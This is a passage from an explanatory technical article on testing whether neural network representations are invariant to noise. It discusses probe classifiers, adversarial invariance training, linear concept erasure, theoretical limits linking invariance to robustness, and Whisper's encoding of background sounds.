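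Suppose we have 1,000 clean and 1,000 noisy codes, and one unit is always 0 for clean inputs and 0.001 for noisy ones. The other units vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. The SVM needs a weight of 2,000 on the informative unit to put the two classes on opposite edges of the margin, so ½‖w‖² would be 2 million. With C = 1, setting all the weights to zero gives an objective of only 2,000. The best solution can't have a higher objective than that, so no weight can exceed 63, and the informative unit can change the SVM's output by at most 0.063. Variation in the other units can easily outweigh this, so the accuracy may be close to 50%.

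Either of two changes fixes the problem. The first is to set C to 10,000. Zero weights then give a training objective of 20 million, and separating the classes gives a lower one. The second is to multiply the informative unit's values by 1,000, so that a weight of 2 separates the classes and the objective is only 2. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation has much the same effect as the second change.

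A Gaussian kernel has the same weakness. Suppose one unit has a standard deviation of 100 and another changes from 0 to 1 when there is noise. A kernel wide enough for the first unit gives a clean code and its noisy copy a similarity of 0.9999. After scaling the units and adjusting the kernel width to match, the similarity is about 0.14, and the SVM can separate the two.

These steps are simple but easy to omit. Hsu, Chang and Lin, in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, blame such omissions for the poor results that beginners often get. Lin adds in a set of slides that many users skip scaling and try a few settings at random, so the software's default values have a surprisingly large effect. In another of their 2014 experiments, Li and colleagues called normalisation "critical" for an SVM because their features differed in scale by a few orders of magnitude. A Gaussian kernel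 worked better than a linear one in that experiment, but the linear kernel did better in 8 of 12 comparisons when they applied SVMs directly to product reviews, so neither kernel is a safe default.

Normalising vectors, a standard step for linear classifiers, can hide the effect of noise. *Linear and Kernel Classification* describes a common recipe that normalises each vector to length 1 and then picks the C with the highest cross-validation accuracy. If noise mainly changes the length of the code, as in the image denoiser described earlier, the first step removes that change before the probe is trained. Scaling each unit across the whole dataset does not remove it.

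The number of training codes matters as much as the settings. In the earlier Gaussian example, which had 768 independent numbers and a best possible accuracy of 92%, a simple probe that estimates the centre of each cloud and assigns codes to the nearer one would reach about 62% with 10 training codes of each kind, 79% with 100 and 90% with 1,000. With few codes, random errors in the 768 estimated shifts outweigh the real shifts. Reducing the number of dimensions can help, but only if it keeps the directions in which noise shifts the codes. An easy check is to retrain the probe on a quarter of the codes and then on half. If accuracy is still rising when all the codes are in use, the score is too low.

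### Reporting the strongest probe

Each probe's score is a lower bound on how well clean and noisy representations can be told apart, so it makes sense to report the highest score from several kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a small neural network. Each classifier should use all the dimensions, scaled beforehand, and its settings should be chosen by cross-validation that keeps each image and its noisy copy in the same fold.

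Choosing the probe with the highest test score, then reporting that score, would introduce a new bias. Suppose the clean and noisy codes have the same distribution and ten probes each guess independently on 2,000 test codes. Every probe has a true accuracy of 50%, but the highest of the ten scores will average 51.7%. The experimenter should therefore choose the probe using one set of images and score only that probe on another.

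Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, automated this procedure. They give half of the data to software that tries many models, tunes them and combines the best within a time limit set by the user, and they keep the other half for the test. Their test compares the model's average output on the two sets instead of measuring its accuracy, and they prove that training with an ordinary squared loss leads to the output function with the greatest statistical power. They get the p-value from a permutation test that shuffles the model's outputs without retraining it. Counting the real result as one of the shuffles keeps the false-alarm rate correct even for small samples. For a noise probe, the shuffles would have to stay within pairs. Kübler and colleagues also advise researchers who know how their samples might differ to build that knowledge into the test. For example,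 someone who suspects that noise changes the length of the code could add a probe that reads only the length.

The scores of the lower-scoring classifiers are also worth publishing. If logistic regression scores 52% and a Gaussian-kernel SVM scores 80%, the representations contain information about the noise that a linear layer cannot easily use, and a reader needs both scores to know that.

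## Encoders trained to defeat a classifier

Researchers can also use a clean-or-noisy classifier to train an encoder. In *adversarial invariance training*, they train the classifier to label codes and, at the same time, train the encoder to make those labels wrong. The classifier's accuracy often falls to about 50%, which looks like a good result on a noise probe. But Elazar and Goldberg showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) that a new classifier trained on the finished codes can still do clearly better than chance.

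### The objective and the reversed gradient

The method jointly trains three networks, an encoder f, a task head t and a classifier a. Researchers call the classifier the *adversary* or discriminator. Each input x has a task label y and a noise label d. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a network assigns high probability to the correct label.

adversary: minimise L(a(f(x)), d)

encoder and task head: minimise L(t(f(x)), y) − λ L(a(f(x)), d)

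Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. The constant λ sets how much this counts relative to the task.

Ganin and colleagues, working on domain adaptation, combined both objectives in one training step by placing a *gradient-reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the code on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient returning to the encoder by −λ in the backward pass.

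Suppose the encoder outputs a single number h, and the adversary assigns the label "noisy" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). For a noisy input with h = 0.5, the probability is 73%, and the derivative of the adversary's loss with respect to h is −0.54. Ordinary gradient descent would raise h, making the noise easier to recognise. With λ = 1, the gradient reversal layer changes −0.54 to +0.54, so the encoder's update lowers h. The adversary's own weights receive the ordinary gradient, so it continues to learn.

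### Two early uses on noisy signals

*Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition* used a variant of this method. Its encoder term raises the probability of the wrong noise label instead of lowering the probability of the right one. The paper gives stability as the reason. The variant gives the encoder a strong signal when the noise is most obvious. If the adversary assigns 99% probability to the right label, the reversed gradient at its output has a size of 0.01, while the variant's is 0.99.

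The speech network had six layers, and the adversary took the output of the fourth as its input. The researchers trained the network on clean speech plus one to six types of noise, and tested it on all six types and on a second microphone. The table gives the share of words the network got wrong.

| Noise types in training | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.14% | 16.36% |
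| 2 | 17.39% | 15.56% |
| 3 | 14.67% | 14.24% |
| 4 | 13.84% | 13.61% |
| 5 | 13.02% | 13.41% |
| 6 | 12.60% | 12.62% |

The adversary helped most when the training data contained only one or two types of noise. These results concern task robustness, and the paper reports no noise probe on the finished codes. It does report that the adversary underfitted, meaning it failed to learn its own task well. Such an adversary would have low accuracy even on codes with an obvious trace of noise.

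Casas, Klimmek and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Signal Denoising with Encoder-Decoder Networks*, used an adversary to clean up motion-sensor readings and electrocardiograms. When they updated the encoder, they used the adversary's gradient only for noisy signals, to move their codes towards those of clean signals. The adversary raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the restored motion signals from 25.21 to 32.08 dB. For electrocardiograms, the ratio rose from 4.24 to 5.30 dB, but a simpler network without an adversary reached 5.09 dB.

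Casas and colleagues use t-SNE plots as evidence that the clean and noisy codes had aligned. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a plane in a way that tends to keep close neighbours together. The two sets of points lie apart at the start of training and overlap at the end. But if noise shifts every code slightly in the same direction, and different signals have very different codes, each noisy code will still appear beside its clean counterpart. The two sets will then overlap in the plot even though a linear classifier could separate them perfectly. They do not report training a classifier on the codes afterwards. Their decoder also receives features from earlier encoder layers through shortcut connections, so noise could reach it without passing through the code that the adversary receives.

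### Why the adversary's accuracy is not a measurement

Unlike a noise probe, which learns from fixed codes, an adversary learns from codes that change with every update in a way that worsens its current predictions.

In an extreme case, this can give the adversary an average accuracy of 50% on codes that are always perfectly separable. Suppose the code is 1 for noisy inputs and −1 for clean ones, and the adversary labels positive codes "noisy", so it is always right. Training then changes the encoder until the two values swap, and the adversary's accuracy drops to 0%. The adversary learns the new rule, the encoder swaps the values back, and so on. A new classifier trained on the codes from any one stage would score 100%.

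The adversary's accuracy can also stay low because its weights have settled into a poor solution that suited earlier codes. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by fitting the SVM after they had trained their MMD autoencoder.

### Elazar and Goldberg's test

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder read a tweet word by word and used its final state as the code. One task head predicted whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and another whether it had mentioned another user. The adversary predicted the author's race, gender or age group. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location. All the classes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

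In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. The new classifier's accuracy was 56.0% on the same 10,000 test tweets, about 12 standard errors above chance. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, its accuracy was 59.7%, so the total variation distance is at least 0.19. The encoder apparently suppressed race less well on unfamiliar text, which is a good reason to test it on new inputs.

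The same thing happened with the other attributes. In all four experiments the adversary ended within four points of 50%.

| Task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, adversarial encoder | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
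| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training therefore did remove some of the information, though very little in the case of gender.

One possible explanation was that the encoder had overfit, removing the attribute from its training tweets but not from others. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%. Accuracies ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so information about the attribute remained even in the representations of tweets used for adversarial training.

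They also tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, varying λ from 0.5 to 5, and using several adversaries at once with different starting weights. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy for the best setting of each kind.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| More hidden units | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
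| Different λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

None of these reached chance, and no approach was best for all three attributes. Stronger pressure also harmed the main task. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Regularly restarting the adversary from new weights, adding layers and starting its training early did not improve the results further.

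Part of the leak may have come from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders and ten new classifiers, and looked for tweets where at least nine of the classifiers correctly predicted the author's race. The words in these tweets were significantly rarer than those in tweets where the classifiers were evenly split. They suggest that training had updated the encoder's vectors for rare words too few times to remove the association with race.

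These attributes are demographic, but the objective is the same whether d stands for race or noise, and the classifier still has to learn from codes that change as the encoder trains. An uncommon type of noise could leave a trace for the same reason a rare word does. The size of the gap may differ, because noise experiments can generate unlimited new noisy copies for the adversary to learn from, and a simple noise may leave fewer kinds of clue than a dialect does.

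Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same pattern in a network that predicts the age of mice from gene activity. The adversary predicted sex, tissue, measuring platform and source dataset. They updated it five times per training step to make it strong, and its loss rose and levelled off, as expected when the encoder suppresses the attributes. Yet logistic regression, trained afterwards on the codes, still recovered considerable information about them. Since the adversary was a deep network, it is unlikely that it failed because it lacked capacity. Paul and colleagues point out that removing an attribute completely may conflict with predicting age when the two are correlated. If one dataset contained mostly old mice, for example, a code that contained information about age would also contain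 some about the dataset.

### Reporting a probe trained afterwards

The remedy is to freeze the encoder, train a new classifier and report its accuracy alongside the task accuracy. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports both accuracies for nuisances such as the lighting of a face. In *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the new classifier is a two-layer neural network trained after the encoder.

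Their own method needs no nuisance labels. It splits the code into two parts, one for the task and one for everything else. A decoder rebuilds the input from the second part and a deliberately damaged copy of the first, which encourages the encoder to put irrelevant details in the second part. Two adversaries are trained to predict each part from the other, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

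Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, instead multiply each unit of the code by a number between 0 and 1, which a separate network computes from the input. The adversary's gradient affects only that network. They update the adversary ten times as often as the rest of the model, and they replace the true nuisance labels with random ones when updating the rest. The random labels push the adversary towards chance rather than towards reliably wrong answers, which would still contain the nuisance information.

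The papers compare several methods on computer-generated images of 1,393 chairs. The task is to identify the chair, and the probe predicts which of four directions it faces, so chance accuracy is 25%.

| Training | Chair identified | Direction, probe trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 67% | 70% |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | 68% | 69% |
| MMD penalty | 70% | 43% |
| Split code | 74% | 34% |
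| Forgetting | 84% | 25% |

An adversary trained on the direction labels made almost no difference to what a new network could recover, while the MMD penalty removed much more. The forgetting method scores at chance, which is much better evidence than an adversary at chance, but this result applies only to a two-layer network. Very small multipliers could hide information from a probe that reads unscaled codes, although a penalty in the training objective reduces this risk by pushing the multipliers towards exactly 0 or 1.

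Making a network invariant to one nuisance can make it less robust to another. In the 2018 paper, a network trained with an adversary for rotation recognised 81.6% of digits with thinned strokes, compared with 87.2% for a network trained only on the task.

Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), in *Content is What Remains*, used separate probes to evaluate a speech tokenizer, which turns a recording into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list. They trained it without an adversary, by teaching it to produce similar codes for different people saying the same sentence and for altered copies of the same recording. A speaker probe's accuracy fell from 93.1% on HuBERT, the speech encoder they started from, to 1.2% on the tokenizer, and an emotion probe's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 32.1%. The word error rate in speech recognition also fell, from 10.99% to 9.79%, so the encoder had kept the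 information needed to recognize words.

They fed in recordings of noise without speech and counted the distinct symbols, rather than training a noise probe. HuBERT's codes produced 139 different symbols and the new tokenizer produced one. This shows that the tokenizer treats pure noise uniformly, but not that noisy speech receives the same symbols as clean speech. A version trained without noise had the same 1.2% speaker accuracy but used 198 symbols for pure noise, so the speaker probe did not indicate how the encoder handled noise.

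### Erasing the linear trace

The noise label can be provably hidden from linear classifiers without training an adversary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant answer if and only if all classes have the same mean code. This holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

One direction of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average output over a set of codes equals its output for the mean code, so if the clean and noisy codes have the same mean, the predictor's average output is the same for both. With a convex loss, its average loss on each set is at least the loss at that average output. A constant predictor that always gives that output therefore does at least as well.

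The method shifts each code just enough to make the means equal. Let δ be the mean clean code minus the mean noisy code, μ the mean of all codes, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. For two classes, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula in the paper reduces to

r(z) = z − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

With equal numbers of clean and noisy codes, the mean clean code is μ + δ/2. The fraction is then ½, so the formula moves this mean to μ. It also moves the mean noisy code, μ − δ/2, to μ. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that equalise the means, this one changes the codes least on average.

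The paper tests the method on biographies encoded by BERT, a language model. After the edit, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee applies to the loss but not to accuracy. In the earlier example, where a number is 0 for clean inputs and −1 or 1 for noisy ones, both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. A hand-picked threshold is nevertheless right 75% of the time. Equalising the means also doesn't remove differences in spread or shape, which a non-linear classifier can use.

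Extending the guarantee to non-linear classifiers looks difficult. *LEACE* cites attempts with kernels, where erasing a property for one kernel did not work well for others. It conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the codes, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. It also leaves open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode the property non-linearly. Logistic regression is mathematically guaranteed to score at chance after the method is applied, so only a non-linear probe can reveal whether a trace of the noise remains.

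## Why low accuracy does not establish robustness

If a noise probe has unlimited data and can use any difference between clean and noisy codes, a score of 50% means that the total variation distance between their distributions is zero and the encoder has exact distributional invariance. Even then, a model that uses these codes may be useless, or may fail when someone adds noise.

### Three encoders with perfect scores

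Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, begin their analysis with an encoder that gives every input the same code. Every probe then scores 50%, but the code is useless for recognising digits. A partial collapse is harder to notice. If an encoder gives 3s and 8s the same code but keeps the other digits apart, a task head can still reach 90% accuracy with or without noise, and the probe still scores 50%.

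Suppressing the probe's accuracy does not require robustness. An encoder could represent clean 3s as 0 and clean 8s as 1, with noise always flipping the bit. If there are equal numbers of 3s and 8s, no probe can tell clean from noisy representations better than chance, yet the task head's accuracy falls from 100% to 0% under noise. If 70% of the images are 3s, the share of 0s drops from 70% to 30% under noise, and a probe can be right 70% of the time. With more classes of equal size, noise can swap the codes among classes without changing how often each code appears, for example by giving 3s the code for 8s, 8s the code for 5s, and 5s the code for 3s.

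A second example from Zhao and colleagues, restated here in terms of noise, shows that retraining the task head on noisy data would not necessarily help. Clean inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 for those above −½ and 0 for the rest. Noisy inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 for those below 1½ and 0 for the rest. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right on the raw inputs. The encoder adds 1 to negative numbers and subtracts 1 from positive ones, which spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer for a code of 0.8 is then 1 if the input was clean and 0 if it was noisy. Whatever the head answers, it is wrong in one of the two cases, so its clean and noisy error rates always add up to 100%.

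An encoder can also handle the tested noise perfectly and fail on another kind. Suppose it restores zeroed pixels without error and outputs the correct digit if the top-left pixel is 0, but the next digit up otherwise. That pixel is background in MNIST, so it is already 0 and zeroing pixels never changes it, but brightening the whole image slightly would make every answer wrong.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, found a milder version in a network trained to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the vertices. When they placed an unrelated second graph beside the original, none of the network's answers about the original changed in 9,090 graphs that it had solved perfectly. When they joined the two graphs by a single edge, which also leaves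 the right answers unchanged, at least one answer changed in 6.06% of cases. This network passes information only along edges, so the added graph could not have affected the answers without the connecting edge.

### Probing within each class

Training a separate noise probe for each task class makes the flipped bit easy to detect. Among the 3s, every clean code is 0 and every noisy code is 1, so the probe is always right. The probe for the 8s is also always right.

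A single probe that receives the class as an extra input can also work, but only if it is nonlinear. The bit and the class form four equally common combinations, and the input is noisy in the two where they disagree. A linear probe can classify only three of the four correctly, so it would score 75% instead of 100%.

Matching distributions within each class give a real guarantee about the task. For a class y, let A be the set of codes that the task head labels y. The head's accuracy on clean members of the class is the share of their codes that fall in A, and its accuracy on noisy members is the share of the noisy codes that do. The two shares can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) within that class. Averaging over classes gives

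accuracy lost to noise ≤ average TV within classes

for every task head that reads only the code. If the average is zero, the tested noise costs no accuracy at all.

Noise can still change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. If a head is right about 90% of the clean 3s, noise could make it fail on a different 10%. Its answers would then change for 20% of the 3s, but its accuracy would stay at 90%. The guarantee also covers only the task that defines the classes. Suppose one unit records whether a digit slants left or right, both slants are equally common within each digit, and noise always reverses the unit. Probes within digit classes score 50%, and a digit classifier can ignore the unit, but a head that uses it to predict slant is always wrong on noisy inputs. Comparing each clean code with its noisy copy would reveal the reversal.

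Probing within classes doesn't help with the constant encoder or with untested kinds of noise. It also gives each probe less data, about a tenth as much for ten digits, so each is more likely to miss a small difference.

### When class proportions differ

When every noisy input is a copy of a clean one, both sets contain the same proportion of each class. In natural recordings they may not, and forcing the codes to match can then damage the task. Zhao and colleagues prove that

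clean error + noisy error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

where d_Y is the distance between the class proportions in the two sets and d_Z the distance between their codes. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. Better-matched codes have a smaller d_Z and so a higher minimum error.

For tasks with two classes, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a simpler version:

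clean error + noisy error ≥ difference in class proportions − TV between codes

Suppose 10% of the clean recordings and 50% of the noisy ones contain angry speech, and the codes have exactly the same distribution in both sets. The task head must then predict "angry" equally often on both. If it predicts "angry" for a share r of each set, its error is at least |r − 0.1| on the clean set and |r − 0.5| on the noisy one, so the two errors add up to at least 40%. For example, a head that is perfect on clean speech predicts "angry" 10% of the time, so in 100 noisy recordings, of which 50 are angry, it misses at least 40 of the angry ones. The Jensen–Shannon version of this bound is much looser and gives a minimum combined error of only 7%.

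For a head to classify anger correctly in every recording in both sets, the total variation distance between the clean and noisy representations must be at least 0.4, so the best possible noise probe would have at least 70% accuracy. An encoder that pushes this accuracy below 70% must remove some information about anger along with the noise.

Zhao and Gordon tested this by training a network on census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. The network was trained against an adversary that predicted gender. At the adversary's highest weight, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.9 to 2.8 points, while the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. The result fits the theory but does not test it closely, because the theoretical minimum for this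 sum at a gap of zero is 19.7%, and the network exceeded that even without the adversary.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks with gradient reversal to transfer digit recognition from one image dataset to another with different class proportions. Accuracy on the new dataset rose in the first few iterations and then slowly declined, although training accuracy on the original dataset kept improving.

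These lower bounds don't help with the flipped bit, because its classes are balanced in both sets and the bound is therefore zero. Zhao and colleagues note the same weakness in their own example with shifted numbers. The problem there is that the right answer for a given code depends on whether the input was noisy. Zhao and Gordon show that if this dependence is weak and the labels themselves contain little randomness, matching codes do lead to similar error rates in the two sets, though both rates can still be high.

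*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match whole distributions "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ, and instead matches distributions within each class. Fairness research uses a similar criterion called *equalized odds*, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes as equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds regardless of class proportions, but matching whole distributions can rule out a perfect classifier.

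### Random noise and worst-case noise

A noise probe tests random noise, but an attacker can choose the change that does the most damage. A small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer is called an *adversarial perturbation*.

Suppose an image with d pixels lies at distance r from a flat boundary between two answers. The shortest perturbation that changes the answer has length r and points straight at the boundary. A random direction is almost at right angles to this perturbation, with a component of only about 1/√d towards or away from the boundary, so random noise needs a length of about r√d to change the answer. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so random noise typically has to be about 28 times as large as the shortest perturbation that changes the answer.

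Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that this relation also holds for boundaries with small enough curvature, and their estimates closely matched measurements on deep networks. They also considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then about r√(d/m), so if m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a length of only about 10r, whatever the size of the image.

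For example, a noise test might add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each of the 784 pixels. This noise has a typical length of 7, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.25. If r is 1, the noise moves the input across the boundary in about one in 30,000 draws, while a perturbation of length 1 directly towards the boundary always reaches it.

Even when random noise triggers such a failure, a probe will barely detect it if it is rare. A failure that occurs once in a million draws can raise the best possible score by at most 0.00005 percentage points, yet an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. An experimenter could instead train the probe on adversarially perturbed inputs, but a score of 50% would then apply only to perturbations found by the method used.

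### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail to respond to changes in the input that alter the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier from reversible steps, so its output contains as many numbers as the image. It uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first.

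The classifier performed about as well as VGG19, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A search for images with nearly identical class scores gave similar results on an ordinary network that cannot run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual cross-entropy loss, which does not push a network to use all the evidence for a class once some of it is enough. To fix this, they train an adversary to predict the class from the ignored numbers and train the network to make the adversary fail, which moves that evidence into the class scores.

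In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to rebuild photographs from class scores alone. It recovered colours, textures, backgrounds and object shapes, but often got left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects wrong. This result is compatible with that of Jacobsen and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. A generator trained on real photographs learns which real photograph usually goes with a set of scores, while Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately constructed unusual images that share the same scores.

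Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined an MNIST classifier that provably keeps the correct answer for 87% of the test digits if no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The team edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, and for 88% of these, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited images. On 100 images from an automated method, which changed the human answer less often, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time.

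This happens because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it alters the image's meaning. Erasing a few strokes can turn an 8 into a 3, while a larger amount of scattered noise leaves it an 8. A limit on the size of changes that allows the harmless noise therefore also allows the erased strokes. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a dataset of tidy, centred digits contains few borderline images.

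In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried training on both kinds of change at once. They found that the earlier automated method often mislabeled its images, so they used labels from ten people.

| Training | Clean digits | Perturbed, same digit | Edited into a new digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
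| Adversarial perturbations | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training recovers much of the lost sensitivity but reduces robustness somewhat. Each of the last two columns is based on 100 images, so the gain from 57.9% to 71.0% is only about two standard errors.

A robust model may also be right to change its answer under a large perturbation, which affects how failures should be counted. In a simplified task, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) shows that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit irrelevant features, while attacks on a robust one alter features that determine the true label.

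The effect of adversarial training also depends on whether one looks at a network's internal codes or its final answers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Feather and colleagues constructed inputs that match the deep-layer activations of a real image or sound, and that people could hardly recognise them. Adversarial training made these inputs more recognisable than any other method did, but not fully recognisable. Robust networks also retained more detail in the reconstructions by Teterwak and colleagues. Adversarial training may therefore reduce excessive invariance in a network's codes while making its final answers too insensitive to small edits. A noise probe measures neither effect, because it never receives an input whose right answer has changed.

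Recent robust models still differ from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of four robust classifiers disagree, and 60 people chose between the two answers. Every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%. Individually, they ranged from 48.6% to 51.3%. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to generate the images, are a fairer test. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

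### Task accuracy beside the probe score

Reporting task accuracy alongside the probe's score rules out some of these possibilities. Low task accuracy on clean digits reveals the constant encoder, and low task accuracy on noisy digits reveals the flipped bit. Li and colleagues did not report either accuracy for their digit networks.

This check can miss excessive invariance. Dong and Qin trained a second kind of graph network, a transformer, to keep its answers when they attached an irrelevant graph by one edge. The share of cases in which an answer wrongly changed fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method, with almost no change in accuracy. But when they attached a graph by two edges in a way that did change the right answer, the network's response rate fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. A different check, changing the weight of an existing edge, showed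 no loss, and the response rate stayed near 99.5%. The useful check was the one that resembled the training noise. For zeroed pixels, the equivalent would be to erase only the strokes whose removal turns an 8 into a 3 and see whether the answer changes.

When Dong and Qin ran the original transformer separately on each part of the graph that stays connected when any one vertex is removed, the wrong changes disappeared and the response rate was 98.1%, so the trade-off was not inherent in the task.

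Accuracy on noisy inputs describes only one task head. A probe tests whether clean and noisy codes match within each class, and a match limits the accuracy that any head for the same task loses to noise, including heads not yet trained. If the average total variation distance (TV) within classes is at most 0.03, any head that is right on about 98% of clean inputs is right on at least about 95% of noisy ones. A trained probe gives only a lower bound on the TV, so it cannot prove that the TV is this small. But when strong probes stay near chance in every class and clean accuracy is high, there is good reason to expect that a new head will also remain accurate under the tested noise.

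## Why high accuracy does not establish fragility

If an encoder has exact pairwise invariance and we add one number to its code, 0 for clean inputs and 1 for noisy ones, the best possible probe accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. But a task head that gives the extra number a weight of zero returns the same answers as before, so the noise still doesn't hurt its performance.

The extra number can even help. In Zhao and colleagues' example with shifted inputs, the right answer for a code depended on whether the input was noisy, so no head could classify both kinds correctly without the extra number. With it, a non-linear head can apply one rule to clean codes and the opposite rule to noisy ones, which reduces both error rates to zero.

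### Background sounds in Whisper's codes

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that the speech recogniser Whisper is robust to noise even though its codes are not noise-invariant. Speech researchers had commonly assumed that robustness requires such invariance, and many trained their networks accordingly. Whisper's developers trained it on 680,000 hours of internet recordings with transcripts but no labels for background sounds.

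Gong and colleagues first confirmed that Whisper was robust. They mixed clean speech with sounds from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 short environmental recordings in 50 classes. As the sounds got louder, Whisper's word error rate rose less than that of the other recognisers they tested. They then froze each recogniser and trained a linear classifier on every layer to identify which of the 50 classes a sound belonged to. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Whisper's codes gave the highest accuracy. In the other recognisers, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, as one would expect if those layers keep the speech and discard the rest. In Whisper's last layer, the codes still contained plenty of information about the sounds.

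The other recognisers still held information about the sounds in some of their layers. A linear classifier given a weighted average of all layers identified 82.2% of the sounds from HuBERT X-Large, 78.5% from a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for robustness, and 90.2% from Whisper. It identified 87.0% from Whisper's last layer alone. AST, a network designed to recognise sounds, reached 88.8% after its developers trained all of its weights for the task.

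For each of the 50 sounds, Gong and colleagues also compared the last-layer probe's F1 score with the rise in Whisper's word error rate when the sound's power increased from a hundredth of the speech's power to ten times as much as the speech's. Sounds that the probe identified well tended to raise the error rate less. Whisper was robust to few of the sounds that the probe identified badly, but it also failed on some that the probe identified well, probably because those sounds overlap heavily with speech. The researchers conclude that the potential to recognise a sound is "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness to it. In their interpretation, Whisper first encodes the background sound and then transcribes the words in a way that depends on it, much like the non-linear head in the example above.

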